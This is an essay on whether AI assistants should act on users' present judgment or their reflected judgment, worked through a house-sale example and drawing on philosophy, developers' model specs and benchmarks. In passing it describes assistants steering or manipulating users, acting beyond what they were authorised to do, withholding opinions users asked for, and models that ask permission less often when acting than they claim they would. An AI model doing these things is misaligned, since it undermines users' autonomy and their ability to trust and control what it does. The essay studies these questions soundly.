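# Should AI Follow What People Think Now or What They Would Think After Reflection?

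## What it means to defer to someone who has not finished thinking

AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks for people, and many can also send messages, make purchases or deal with other people on a user's behalf. Developers intend these assistants to serve their users, but it is unclear what that requires when a user has not made up their mind. What the user wants when they ask can differ from what they would want after more thought, and the assistant may be able to predict or influence the conclusion they would reach. Researchers in AI ethics and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about what the assistant should do in this situation.

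A person's *present judgment* is what they believe, want or decide now, given the information they have and the thinking they have done so far. Their *reflected judgment* is what they would believe, want or decide after more information, time and careful thought. To *defer* to someone is to act on their judgment even when one's own differs.

Suppose Ines has inherited a house, and a buyer's offer for it expires tonight. She leans towards accepting but says she needs more time to think. She has authorised her assistant to answer the buyer. The assistant could accept, refuse or ask for an extension. Before the deadline, it could also give Ines information or argue with her, though it can produce arguments much faster than she can weigh them. Her present judgment includes both a leaning towards selling and a belief that she isn't ready to decide. Accepting because of the leaning would override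 her request for time, but if the assistant respects that request by staying silent, the offer lapses and she has in effect refused.

### Why present and reflected judgment differ

Sometimes the person lacks a fact. Ines may not know that similar houses on the street have sold for much more. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of whether assistants support people's control over their own lives, covers this kind of gap. In one group of tests, a simulated user writes a paragraph dense with information, one item of which is false, and makes no request. A model scores well if it corrects the error. The reasoning is that misinformed people act against their own goals, so contradicting them can support their agency. In another group of tests, a model gets credit for asking about a fact that it lacks itself.

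A person can also have all the facts and combine them badly. Ines might count the inheritance tax against keeping the house, although she owes it whether or not she sells. The sunk-cost effect is a similar mistake, in which people persist with a failing plan because of what they have already put into it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which reviews research on how preferences form, cites a meta-analysis that found the effect robust across economic decisions.

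Even if Ines has the facts and her arithmetic is right, she may never have had to weigh a family house against financial ease, in which case she has no stored answer. Fischhoff (2012) writes in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. Slovic adds in *The construction of preference* that people often do this while someone is questioning them. Logically equivalent questions can produce different rankings of the same options, which led him to ask in what sense the preferences exist at all. "Would you take this offer?" and "What is the house worth to you?" may draw inconsistent answers from Ines, and whichever question an assistant asks helps shape the view it is trying to learn.

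Values also change over the years. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, in *The end of history illusion*, surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, participants tended to report a good deal of change behind them and to expect much less of it ahead. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on participants' memories of their former selves and had no data on actual change. The objection is fair, but it bears much more on how badly people foresee change than on whether they change. Kanwal and Tran cite other evidence of change, from longitudinal studies that show systematic shifts in personality across adulthood and from research in which older people give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships.

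It is doubtful that this kind of change counts as reflection. Suppose that Ines, at seventy, strongly wishes she had kept the house. If she came to that wish by thinking the matter through, she has corrected her earlier judgment. But if she has only grown older and lonelier, new values have replaced her old ones, and it is unclear why her later wishes should override the ones she has today, while she still owns the house.

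How much the assistant can do tonight depends on the source of the gap. It can give Ines a sale price in one sentence and point out the tax error in another, and she would probably thank it for both. It has no comparable way to give her a settled view of what the house means to her.

### Acting, advising and believing

An assistant can defer to Ines in what it does, what it advises or what it believes, without deferring in all three. It might believe the price is too low, tell her so, and send her acceptance anyway. It might keep its opinion of the price to itself. Or it might drop that opinion, because Ines grew up on the street and knows the houses.

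The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) draws a similar line between theoretical authorities, such as a doctor whose diagnosis is a reason to believe something, and practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act. *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body* (Koltonski, 2016) describes practical deference as treating another person's judgment, because it is theirs, as a very strong reason to act that also rules out acting on your own judgment. You need not think the other person is correct. Koltonski argues that when close friends reasonably disagree about how to pursue one friend's goal, the question "What are we to do?" gives way to "Which of us is to decide?" The argument needs further work before it applies to an assistant, which can't expect the same deference in return, but the question of who decides fits Ines's evening well.

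When someone delegates in order to get better decisions, deferring in belief and deferring in action go together. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) restates a result from the theory of rational deference that, under standard conditions, a person adopts an expert's probabilities on learning them if and only if she would willingly let that expert decide for her. An assistant that regarded Ines as the better judge of house prices would therefore both believe her estimate and act on it. Koltonski's reason for deferring to her applies even where she is no expert, because it depends on whose end is at stake.

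People seem to hold advice and action to different standards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 participants, then built three AI advisers for each of them. One matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. After reading the advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, participants most often chose to consult the one that argued from their own values to the opposite decision (40% of selections). That preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They chose no adviser 12% of the time for consultation, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, so participants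 might sometimes have made the opposite decision themselves. Even so, the rise in refusals suggests that willingness to hear an assistant's view is poor evidence of willingness to let it decide.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and had them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. It then gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model stopped to ask the user less often when doing the task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The three human annotators often disagreed about the right response, but the drop does not depend on their labels because it compares each model with itself. A developer who wants to know whether an assistant would check with Ines before selling her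 house should therefore watch it handle a sale, because what it says it would do may be misleading.

Ines's case also fits none of Pochampally's four responses neatly. She has already given permission to answer, and there may be no missing fact she could supply. If the assistant asks her to confirm the sale, she can truthfully reply that she does not know yet.

### What an aligned assistant could be aligned with

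*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. *Aligned* has several meanings, but this narrow one is the most useful here. It covers the AI's motives and leaves out its knowledge and skill, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to get what they wanted. Such an assistant also has to judge when to ask, by weighing how much the decision matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be.

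Even if Ines's assistant is aligned in this sense and has no aims of its own to advance at her expense, it still has to work out what serving her requires. Christiano concedes that the phrase "what H wants", where H is the person, is even more troublesome than "trying".

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an assistant might follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A few extra details about Ines, added only for this comparison, show how much these can differ. She has spent her weekends repairing the house. She does not know that the offer is below the market price. Her debts are damaging her health, and she once promised a cousin the first chance to buy.

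| What the assistant follows | Meaning | Answer to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What Ines tells it to do | Any reply at all satisfies "answer the buyer" |
| Expressed intentions | What she means by what she says | Ask for an extension |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | Refuse, if the repairs show attachment; accept, if she was preparing a sale |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Refuse at this price, or ask for more |
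| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Accept, if clearing the debts now would do her more good than a higher price later |
| Values | What the assistant morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it | Hold off until the cousin has had a chance to buy |

Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five when taken alone. Following instructions literally leads to the fate of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Intentions can be misinformed or irrational. Behaviour is always compatible with many sets of preferences, as Ines's weekends of repairs illustrate. People also choose things that harm them, or lower their hopes to fit a life of deprivation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

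Informed preferences come closest to reflected judgment, but the two are not the same. Gabriel means the preferences a person would have if they had full information and reasoned well about how to achieve their ends. That information and reasoning would correct Ines's ignorance of the market and her mistake about the tax, but would not determine how much the house should matter to her or what she will value at seventy. Nobody can observe informed preferences directly, either, so the assistant has to correct the preferences it does observe, and somebody has to choose how.

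Interests seem a firmer guide, since most people agree that health, security and social relationships are part of a good life. But Gabriel also includes autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own judgments and values. If an assistant sold the house for Ines's benefit without her deciding to sell, it would harm that interest while promoting others. Gabriel prefers principles that combine some direction from the person with objective limits, as John Stuart Mill's harm principle does by leaving people free to act unless they harm someone else. Apart from the promise to the cousin, little in the sale would breach such a limit, so the decision would return to Ines. It would still be unclear whether her leaning, her request for time or her eventual view should count as her direction.

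*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons. Preferences therefore carry information about those things and can serve as a proxy for them, but AI should not treat preferences as the target. On this reading, Ines's leaning towards a sale and her hesitation are both evidence of what she cares about.

There are three broad positions on Ines's case. The first is that the assistant should follow her present judgment, even if it expects her to think differently later. The second is that it should work out what she would want after reflection and act on that. The third is that it should help her think, by offering facts, questions and arguments, and leave the decision to her.

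Developers' published rules combine following users' present judgment, following their reflected judgment, and helping them think. In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, a model that disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed may voice its concerns but should then attempt the fix the user's way. Anthropic also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants. Although the user's present judgment decides how the task is done, Anthropic accepts users' reliance on the model only where they would endorse that reliance on reflection. OpenAI, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, puts more weight on helping users think. Its models should enable users to make their own best decisions, giving critical feedback without steering them towards an agenda.

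Sturgeon and colleagues tested something close to this last ideal. Their simulated users ask a model to make an important life decision for them, say they will act on the answer, and give stress or something similar as the reason the model should choose. A model scores well if it leaves the choice with the user. The researchers assume that a model should not settle such matters in one brief exchange, which is reasonable when the user can come back tomorrow, but Ines has only until tonight.

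## The case for following people's present judgment

An assistant that follows Ines's present judgment would write to the buyer tonight and ask for more time, because that is what she now wants. It could first tell her what similar houses have sold for. If she then decided to take the low offer anyway, it would send her acceptance, even if it confidently predicted that she would regret the sale. The position concerns whose judgment settles the matter, so someone can hold it without believing that people's first thoughts are usually right. Ines's present judgment covers how long to think and whose advice to take, as well as whether to sell.

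### Why her word should settle it

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence in *On Liberty* (1859). "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he wrote, and a person's own good is not enough to justify forcing him to do anything. Mill said he would not rely on any idea of right independent of utility, though readers often take this as a claim about rights. He argued that people develop judgment and character by choosing, as muscles grow with use. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin found a second argument in Mill, that being able to choose matters whatever the consequences. He described it in *Paternalism* (1972), an essay on interfering with people's choices, or taking them over, for their own good. If someone has a right of that kind over her house, proof that a different decision would be better for her does not override it. Joel Feinberg, a legal philosopher,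 compared the right to national sovereignty in *Harm to Self* (1986). On that comparison, a state that crosses its neighbour's border to build a useful road still violates the neighbour's sovereignty.

In his later book *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them in the light of higher-order values. Ines exercises that capacity only by doing the reflecting herself, not by having an assistant work out the conclusion she would reach and act on it. The definition therefore doesn't show that acting on that conclusion serves her autonomy, though it seems at first to help the other side because it ties autonomy to reflection.

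By 1983, Dworkin had argued that paternalism does not need coercion. It is enough to usurp someone's decision or interfere with how she reaches it. This answers a possible objection that Mill was worried about force, and an assistant that withholds a message forces nobody. Ines's assistant has authority to answer the buyer, so it could sell the house in her name without threatening her.

Mill also thought that people are usually the best judges of their own lives, because the most ordinary man or woman has far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. When the public interferes in private conduct, he wrote, it probably interferes wrongly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the company's published rules for how its models should behave. It makes a similar point that an assistant can rely only on what it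 can observe in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation.

This argument depends on facts that are changing. Mill compared the individual with a public that judged by general presumptions, but an assistant with access to years of Ines's email may have a more accurate picture of her debts than she does. It almost certainly has more information about local prices. Her advantage is now mainly in knowing what the house means to her, and if Slovic is right about how people construct preferences, she may have no settled answer even to that. Still, where the assistant has better information, it can usually share it and let her decide.

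Another worry is that anyone allowed to act on a guess about Ines's better self has an excuse to ignore what she says. If she objects, they can say she has not thought enough. Isaiah Berlin made this complaint about politics in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), arguing that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies" and oppress them on behalf of those selves. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed building AI around people's extrapolated wishes, warned against extrapolating a friend's wishes.

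A company with a commercial interest, as well as a tyrant, could misuse the power to guess what people would want after reflection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of a user on the free plan who is curious about upgrading but short of money. The assistant should reply that the free plan may well be enough. If it were allowed to act on what users would want after reflection, somebody could easily justify selling the upgrade. A rule of following what people say is easier to police, because users can compare what they asked for with what the assistant did.

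OpenAI gives a related reason for training its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. If the models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason for restraint, though OpenAI still makes a fair number of moral judgments, since it writes the rules that no user can override.

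Following present judgment is also open to abuse. An assistant could talk Ines into selling and then obey her, and it would still be following her present judgment. Defenders of this position therefore also need limits on how an assistant influences people.

### The unsafe bridge and the unfinished thought

Mill himself allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that a bystander knows to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote that the bystander may seize him and turn him back. His reason was that liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But where there is only a risk of harm, Mill thought the man should judge for himself whether to run it, and others should do no more than warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or in a state of excitement or absorption "incompatible with the full use of the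 reflecting faculty".

Feinberg drew a general distinction from cases like this. *Soft paternalism* permits interference only when a choice is substantially involuntary, for instance because the person doesn't know a key fact. If it is unclear whether the choice is voluntary, it permits interference just long enough to find out. *Hard paternalism* permits interference even when the person knows what he is doing. Feinberg imagined a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. Refusing is soft paternalism if the patient wrongly believes the drug is harmless, and hard paternalism if he understands the harm but thinks the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which he doubted was really paternalism at all, and rejected hard paternalism. A defender of present judgment can do the same, because the man on the bridge has not chosen what is about to happen to him.

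Ines's ignorance of local prices resembles the man's ignorance about the bridge, except that there is time to warn her.

Haste is harder to classify. Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree and counted impulse, fatigue and agitation among the things that reduce it. He also required more of it when a choice was riskier or harder to undo. By those standards, a decision to sell a house, made late in the evening against a deadline, may not be voluntary enough. But people leave some thinking undone in nearly every choice. If that were enough to make a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist could overrule almost anyone, and soft paternalism would differ little from hard paternalism.

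It seems better to distinguish people whose thinking is impaired from people who have decided to stop thinking about a question. Suppose Ines says that she has thought about selling her house for a month and wants to get it done. Another month might change her mind, but she has judged that the question is not worth another month, and that decision is hers just as the sale is. Haste does undermine her choice if the buyer invented a deadline to keep her from thinking, or if she is so tired that she misreads the price. In those cases, the assistant can tell her what it suspects or check that she meant what she wrote, without deciding for her.

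In the first description of the evening, she has not yet made any choice, hasty or not, so an assistant that accepted the offer could not justify doing so as respect for her decision.

### How developers have written the position into rules

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that the assistant should inform people without trying to influence them, and make them feel heard. In its example, a user says that the Earth is flat. The assistant mentions the scientific consensus once. When the user insists, it replies that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is not there to persuade.

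This rule was stricter than Mill's, which allowed us to reason with people, persuade them and even entreat them, but not compel them. The stricter rule has some merit when one company's models talk to hundreds of millions of people, since a habit of persuasion that would be harmless in a neighbour could shift opinion across a whole society. But it also risks leaving people with false beliefs that they would gladly give up. OpenAI asked for feedback on this rule in particular because it raises the question of what a model must do to avoid reinforcing misinformation.

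By October 2025 OpenAI had changed the rule. It now forbids the assistant to steer users toward an agenda of its own, and counts concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss controversial topics as possible forms of steering. The company calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". In the flat-Earth example, the assistant now tells a user who simply insists that scientific consensus says otherwise, then adds that it is not there to persuade. If the user explains that the horizon looks flat, the assistant offers evidence, such as a departing ship's hull disappearing before its masts. If a user writes that taxes are bad and invites the assistant to change their mind, OpenAI wants it to argue for taxes, and treats a polite refusal as a violation.

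In another example, a user who is no longer sure they like their partner asks whether to break up. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the assistant begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks when the user's feelings started to change. In the reply it rejects, the assistant says yes, arguing that asking the question shows the relationship is over.

Most exceptions fit Feinberg's soft paternalism. One user has gone two nights without sleep, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flights to Iceland for tomorrow. The assistant should point out the lack of sleep and the impulsive decision, and suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, rather than search for flights. Another user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. The assistant may acknowledge the experience and the stress, but it must not confirm the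 belief. A third user is on live video, working under scaffolding that looks ready to fall. This case is close to Mill's example of the unsafe bridge, and the assistant should warn the user without being asked.

Even in these cases, OpenAI limits what the assistant does. The assistant withholds help with the flights but doesn't stop the user from booking them elsewhere. When a cook walks away from a lit stove, it should stay silent until black smoke rises from the pan. If a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house, the assistant may recommend calling the emergency services, but it would be overstepping if it called the police itself.

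Other parts of the rules are harder to reconcile with following present judgment. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume by default that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. These assumptions are mild and users can override them, but they describe what OpenAI hopes people want, which may differ from what a given user wants. The rule against having an agenda covers the assistant's own agenda, but a developer who builds a product on the model may instruct it to argue against affirmative action, for example, and OpenAI concedes that the end user may not know. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity in this way through its own instructions in ChatGPT, but users of other companies' apps have less protection.

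OpenAI has since revised the rules. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 version that added principles for users under 18, and an August 2026 version that expanded the guidance on teenagers and clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rule on agendas, although the guidance on premises could affect cases like the flat Earth. All of these versions describe intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its released models do not yet fully match.

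In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The 37-page draft is intended to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Microsoft plans to use the code to guide the development of its models from 2027.

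Keeping humans in control of AI is only part of what Ines needs. An assistant that would shut down as soon as she asked could still spend the evening nudging her towards a sale.

### When present judgment gives no clear answer

Critics can reasonably ask whether a confused person has a judgment to follow. Ines might tell the assistant to accept the offer because of her mistake about the inheritance tax. Defenders of present judgment can reply that correcting her does not override her, since she wants to sell for a reason that turns out to be false and would presumably like to know. If she understands the correction and still wants to sell, the assistant should send the acceptance. Some people will persist in plain mistakes under this rule, and defenders have to accept that.

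When a person's instructions change over time, OpenAI generally has the later ones replace the earlier ones. But it also gives the example of a user who is fed up with being passed over for promotion, plans to quit tomorrow and wants a resignation letter, despite having said that saving for a home and keeping a stable income are top priorities. The assistant should raise those goals before it drafts anything, then respect the user's decision once the user understands the concern. Reminding people of what they said earlier presumes much less than predicting what they would think after reflection. It still imposes a delay that the user did not ask for, and an assistant that kept raising new concerns would in effect be refusing the request.

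Ines leans towards accepting the offer and, at the same time, wants to wait. When an assistant is acting in the world and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI tells it to ask if it can, and otherwise to minimise the irreversible harm expected from a misunderstanding. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the assistant proposes archiving them so that the user can get them back. An extension would similarly let Ines decide later. If the buyer refuses and she has fallen asleep, the assistant should probably let the offer lapse, since her permission to answer the buyer hardly covers a sale she said she wasn't ready to make. OpenAI requires the assistant to stay within the scope agreed with the user, and makes no exception for further steps that look good for the user.

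That result is defensible, but it rests partly on a default about unauthorised action. Ines never said that she would rather lose the buyer than sell too soon, so the default settled the matter and needs its own defence, especially if this was the only good offer she was likely to get.

The most awkward case for this position is when Ines says, "You decide." Following her present judgment then seems to require the assistant to decide. Dworkin's account of autonomy supports this, since he held that wanting the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make a person less autonomous. Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good, but handing over one decision gives up far less. So a consistent defender of present judgment should let Ines delegate the sale, provided that she understands what she is delegating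 and can take it back until the assistant replies to the buyer.

In OpenAI's break-up example, by contrast, the user asks for a verdict and the assistant responds with a question. She wants an opinion and hasn't asked the assistant to decide for her, so it could answer frankly and still leave the choice to her. By holding back, it puts her capacity to work things out above her request, much as the tests by Sturgeon and colleagues reward a model for declining to choose. There may be good reasons to hold back, but respecting her present judgment would mean giving her the opinion she asked for.

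Refusing a request sometimes protects other people from harm, and Mill's principle allows refusal in those cases. If a man with two young daughters tells the assistant how he plans to vote and asks it to change his view, OpenAI allows general arguments for the other candidate but no persuasion tailored to him, because anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

Delegation also leaves the assistant without a standard for making the decision. If Ines says only "you decide", her present judgment is that the assistant should choose, but she has given it no guidance on whether to sell. It has to rely on her earlier statements, her interests or an estimate of what she would choose. And if she tells it to do whatever she would want if she had time to think, it can follow her present judgment only by trying to work out what she would want after reflection.

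## The case for acting on what people would want after reflection

If Ines tells her assistant to do whatever she would want with more time to think, the assistant needs some account of what that is. Several philosophers have offered one, for reasons unrelated to AI. They hold that a person's good, or what she has reason to do, depends on her *idealized preferences*, the preferences she would have under specified better conditions, such as full information and no errors of reasoning. If they are right, Ines's leaning towards a sale is at most evidence of what would be good for her, and her assistant might serve her better by acting on the judgment she would reach after reflection, even if she never asked it to.

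### Three accounts of the better-informed self

On the simplest theory, people do well when they get what they want. This theory allows for differences between people and needs no official list of good things. Its weakness is that people want some things only because they are mistaken. Railton (1986) observes in *Moral Realism* that a person's desire for something hardly shows that it is part of their good if, knowing it better, they would wish they had never sought it. Idealized accounts try to correct such mistakes while still basing a person's good on what they want.

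In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt based his account on a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, which requires no therapist. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time, and sees whether her desires change. Sennett's *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* explains that Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive. He ruled out the influence of anyone's prestige, along with evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, because he wanted only facts and logic to affect the person's desires.

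Brandt adds to plain preference satisfaction a way to criticise the things people want for their own sake. Suppose Ines wants to keep the house simply because it is the family house. News about local prices has no bearing on that desire. Brandt would have her repeatedly picture the winter repairs, the long drive to work and the rooms without her parents in them, to see whether the desire lasts. The test doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion of family houses.

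Brandt accepted that his definition makes some desires rational simply because they took hold so firmly in childhood that no information could remove them. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to keep eating. He suggests a separate category of non-rational desires, which information neither weakens nor strengthens. Brandt's result seems right for the love of a childhood home but wrong for a compulsion, so a desire can't be worth acting on just because information wouldn't remove it.

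Railton defines what is good for a person, A, by what an idealized adviser, A+, would want for her. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of herself and her situation. Roughly, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were in A's actual position. Railton asks what A+ wants for A, rather than for herself, because the idealization has changed her. An all-knowing Ines would have no use for a surveyor's report, but she would want the real Ines to read one.

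In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear liquids, even knowing how distasteful he would find them. Another traveller in the same state, Tad, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Railton can explain why Tad recovered and Lonnie didn't, because only Tad's wants matched his interests. A theory that looks only at whether people get what they want can't explain the difference, since both men acted on their wants.

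On this account, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus would recommend them for the same reason. An assistant could therefore learn a good deal about Ines's interests from her debts, health and tastes, without simulating an all-knowing Ines. But Railton cautions that giving someone the information and abilities of an A+ may change the interests one was trying to discover.

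Michael Smith applied the same structure to reasons for action in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, what you have reason to do in a situation is what you would want yourself to do there if you were fully rational. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he explains that a fully rational self has beliefs and desires that are immune to reasoned criticism. It is free of ignorance and error about how to achieve its ends, and its desires are coherent and unified. Full rationality therefore requires more than knowing the facts, since a well-informed person can still have desires that conflict or that come from a passing mood.

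Smith, too, treats the rational self as an adviser. His discussion of a squash player, which García Duque (2019) quotes in *The Concept of 'Rationality' in the Practical Sphere*, shows why. The player has just lost so badly that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would shake the winner's hand. Smith denies that the furious player has reason to do the same, because at close range he might lash out. His rational self would advise him to smile politely and leave. García Duque replies that the rational self could still recommend a handshake, since plenty of angry athletes manage one. That is true of athletes with enough self-control, but it supports Smith's view that good advice depends on what the actual person can manage. Similarly, a fully rational Ines might phone the buyer tonight and bargain, but if the real Ines gives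 way to anyone who sounds disappointed, her rational self would advise her to bargain in writing.

Smith also held that all fully rational people would end up with the same basic desires, which would have given everyone the same moral reasons. He now concedes that his argument for this failed. That matters less for an assistant with one user, because it needs Ines to have a reflected judgment but doesn't need that judgment to match anyone else's.

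The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) groups Brandt and Smith as philosophers who tie a person's reasons to how she would be motivated in better circumstances. Neither their accounts nor Railton's settle who may act on those reasons. Knowing that Lonnie needs clear liquids doesn't entitle a fellow traveller to pour away his milk. The case for acting on what people would want after reflection therefore also has to connect what would be good for someone with what counts as helping her.

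### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known attempt to take that step concerns a machine far more powerful than Ines's assistant. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what people should have a superintelligent AI do if they could reliably get it to do anything. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B.

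Yudkowsky denies that handing over box A would help Fred. Fred wanted the diamond and asked for box A only because he wrongly guessed it was there, so he would be disappointed and would predictably wish he had chosen differently. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B even while asking for box A. *Extrapolation* means working out what Fred would want under better conditions from facts about him as he is now.

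Yudkowsky lists several ways a helper who knew Fred's volition could respond. The helper could advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, secretly move the diamond into A, or let him make the mistake and learn from it. All but the last would probably get Fred his diamond. The options differ in how much Fred decides and how much he finds out, so even perfect knowledge of what he wants doesn't settle what the helper should do. Moving the diamond is the most troubling option, because Fred gets both the box he asked for and the diamond, and never learns that someone stepped in.

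For the superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky proposed acting on the coherent extrapolated volition of all humankind. His definition has eight clauses.

| Clause | What it means | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | Correct people's factual mistakes | Fred would ask for box B |
| "Thought faster" | Add time to think, and also intelligence | After another week, someone replaces an elaborate plan for reaching a banana with a simple one |
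| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Give weight to how people would like to change | Fred plans to murder Steve out of hatred that he disowns; with less hatred, he would be horrified |
| "Had grown up farther together" | Model people influencing one another | Nobody's views develop alone in a padded cell |
| "Converges rather than diverges" | Act where the outcome is predictable, and otherwise leave options open | The AI waits for a decision that humanity has not yet made |
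| "Cohere rather than interfere" | Weigh how strong and settled people's wishes are, as well as counting heads | A strong, clear preference of 10% might offset a weak, confused one of 60% |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Count only the desires that people would want counted | Fred could ask the AI to disregard his hatred |
| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Let the procedure revise or replace itself | Humanity might prefer some quite different system |

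The clause about the people we wish we were takes the AI furthest from the diamond example. In the murder example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts others. The AI reads Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred, which Fred believes is never an appropriate reason to kill. It also finds that his wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. This reasoning is persuasive when the AI can inspect Fred's mind and the act is murder. An assistant that inferred from Ines's emails that she would like to be less sentimental, and sold her house for that reason, would have much weaker evidence and a much weaker justification.

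Yudkowsky wanted to extrapolate people's values because the programmers might be wrong. He complained that others proposed a few great moral principles to build into an AI without asking what would happen if they had chosen badly. Most societies once accepted slavery, and some of what people accept today may look as bad to their descendants. Extrapolation was supposed to anticipate that judgment and keep the programmers from imposing their own values on everybody. This argument is strongest when an AI could permanently determine the future. Ines can usually revise her own values as she goes, so her assistant has less need to do it for her, though she can't easily undo a completed sale.

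### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky didn't think every volition was as clear as Fred's wish for box B. He proposed three rough measures of how uncertain or remote an extrapolation is, and said he would probably replace them with better ones.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about bananas has spread. Ines's volition has a lot of spread if a week of thought could easily lead her to either conclusion.

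*Muddle* is inconsistency, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain if you didn't. Ines may be in this position too, grieving for the house if she sells it and resenting the debts if she keeps it.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated view to the person as she is now, and how firm the steps towards it were. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument before the view seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find the view incomprehensible. The correction to the inheritance tax is a short distance from what Ines thinks tonight.

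Distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, doesn't show whether a change of mind is an improvement. The regret Ines might feel at seventy is quite close to her because she can easily understand it now, whether or not it would come from better thinking.

If spread and muddle grew too large, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the problem open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. In tonight's case, the equivalent is to ask the buyer for an extension or wake Ines.

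### Why a friend should stop sooner than a genie

Yudkowsky had great ambitions for AI, but he wrote that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's volition "beyond the point where the friend would readily agree". He thought people extrapolate too unreliably and have too strong an evolved tendency to meddle in others' lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision is final. Yudkowsky acknowledged that society makes dangerous exceptions to this rule, such as for parents and children.

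Yudkowsky did not extend the limit to the superintelligent AI, which he compared to a genie. He thought humans and genies called for different precautions. In his example, Fred makes a wish that will kill him. The genie tries to explain the danger, but Fred angrily tells it to stop talking back, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him.

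Ines's assistant isn't human either, but Yudkowsky's reasons for restraining friends apply to it fairly well. It can't read her brain, and it may guess poorly what the house means to her. It has no evolved urge to meddle, though its developer may have commercial reasons to want it to steer her. So it should probably observe the same limit as a friend, at least until good evidence shows that it can predict people's reflected judgments much better than their friends can.

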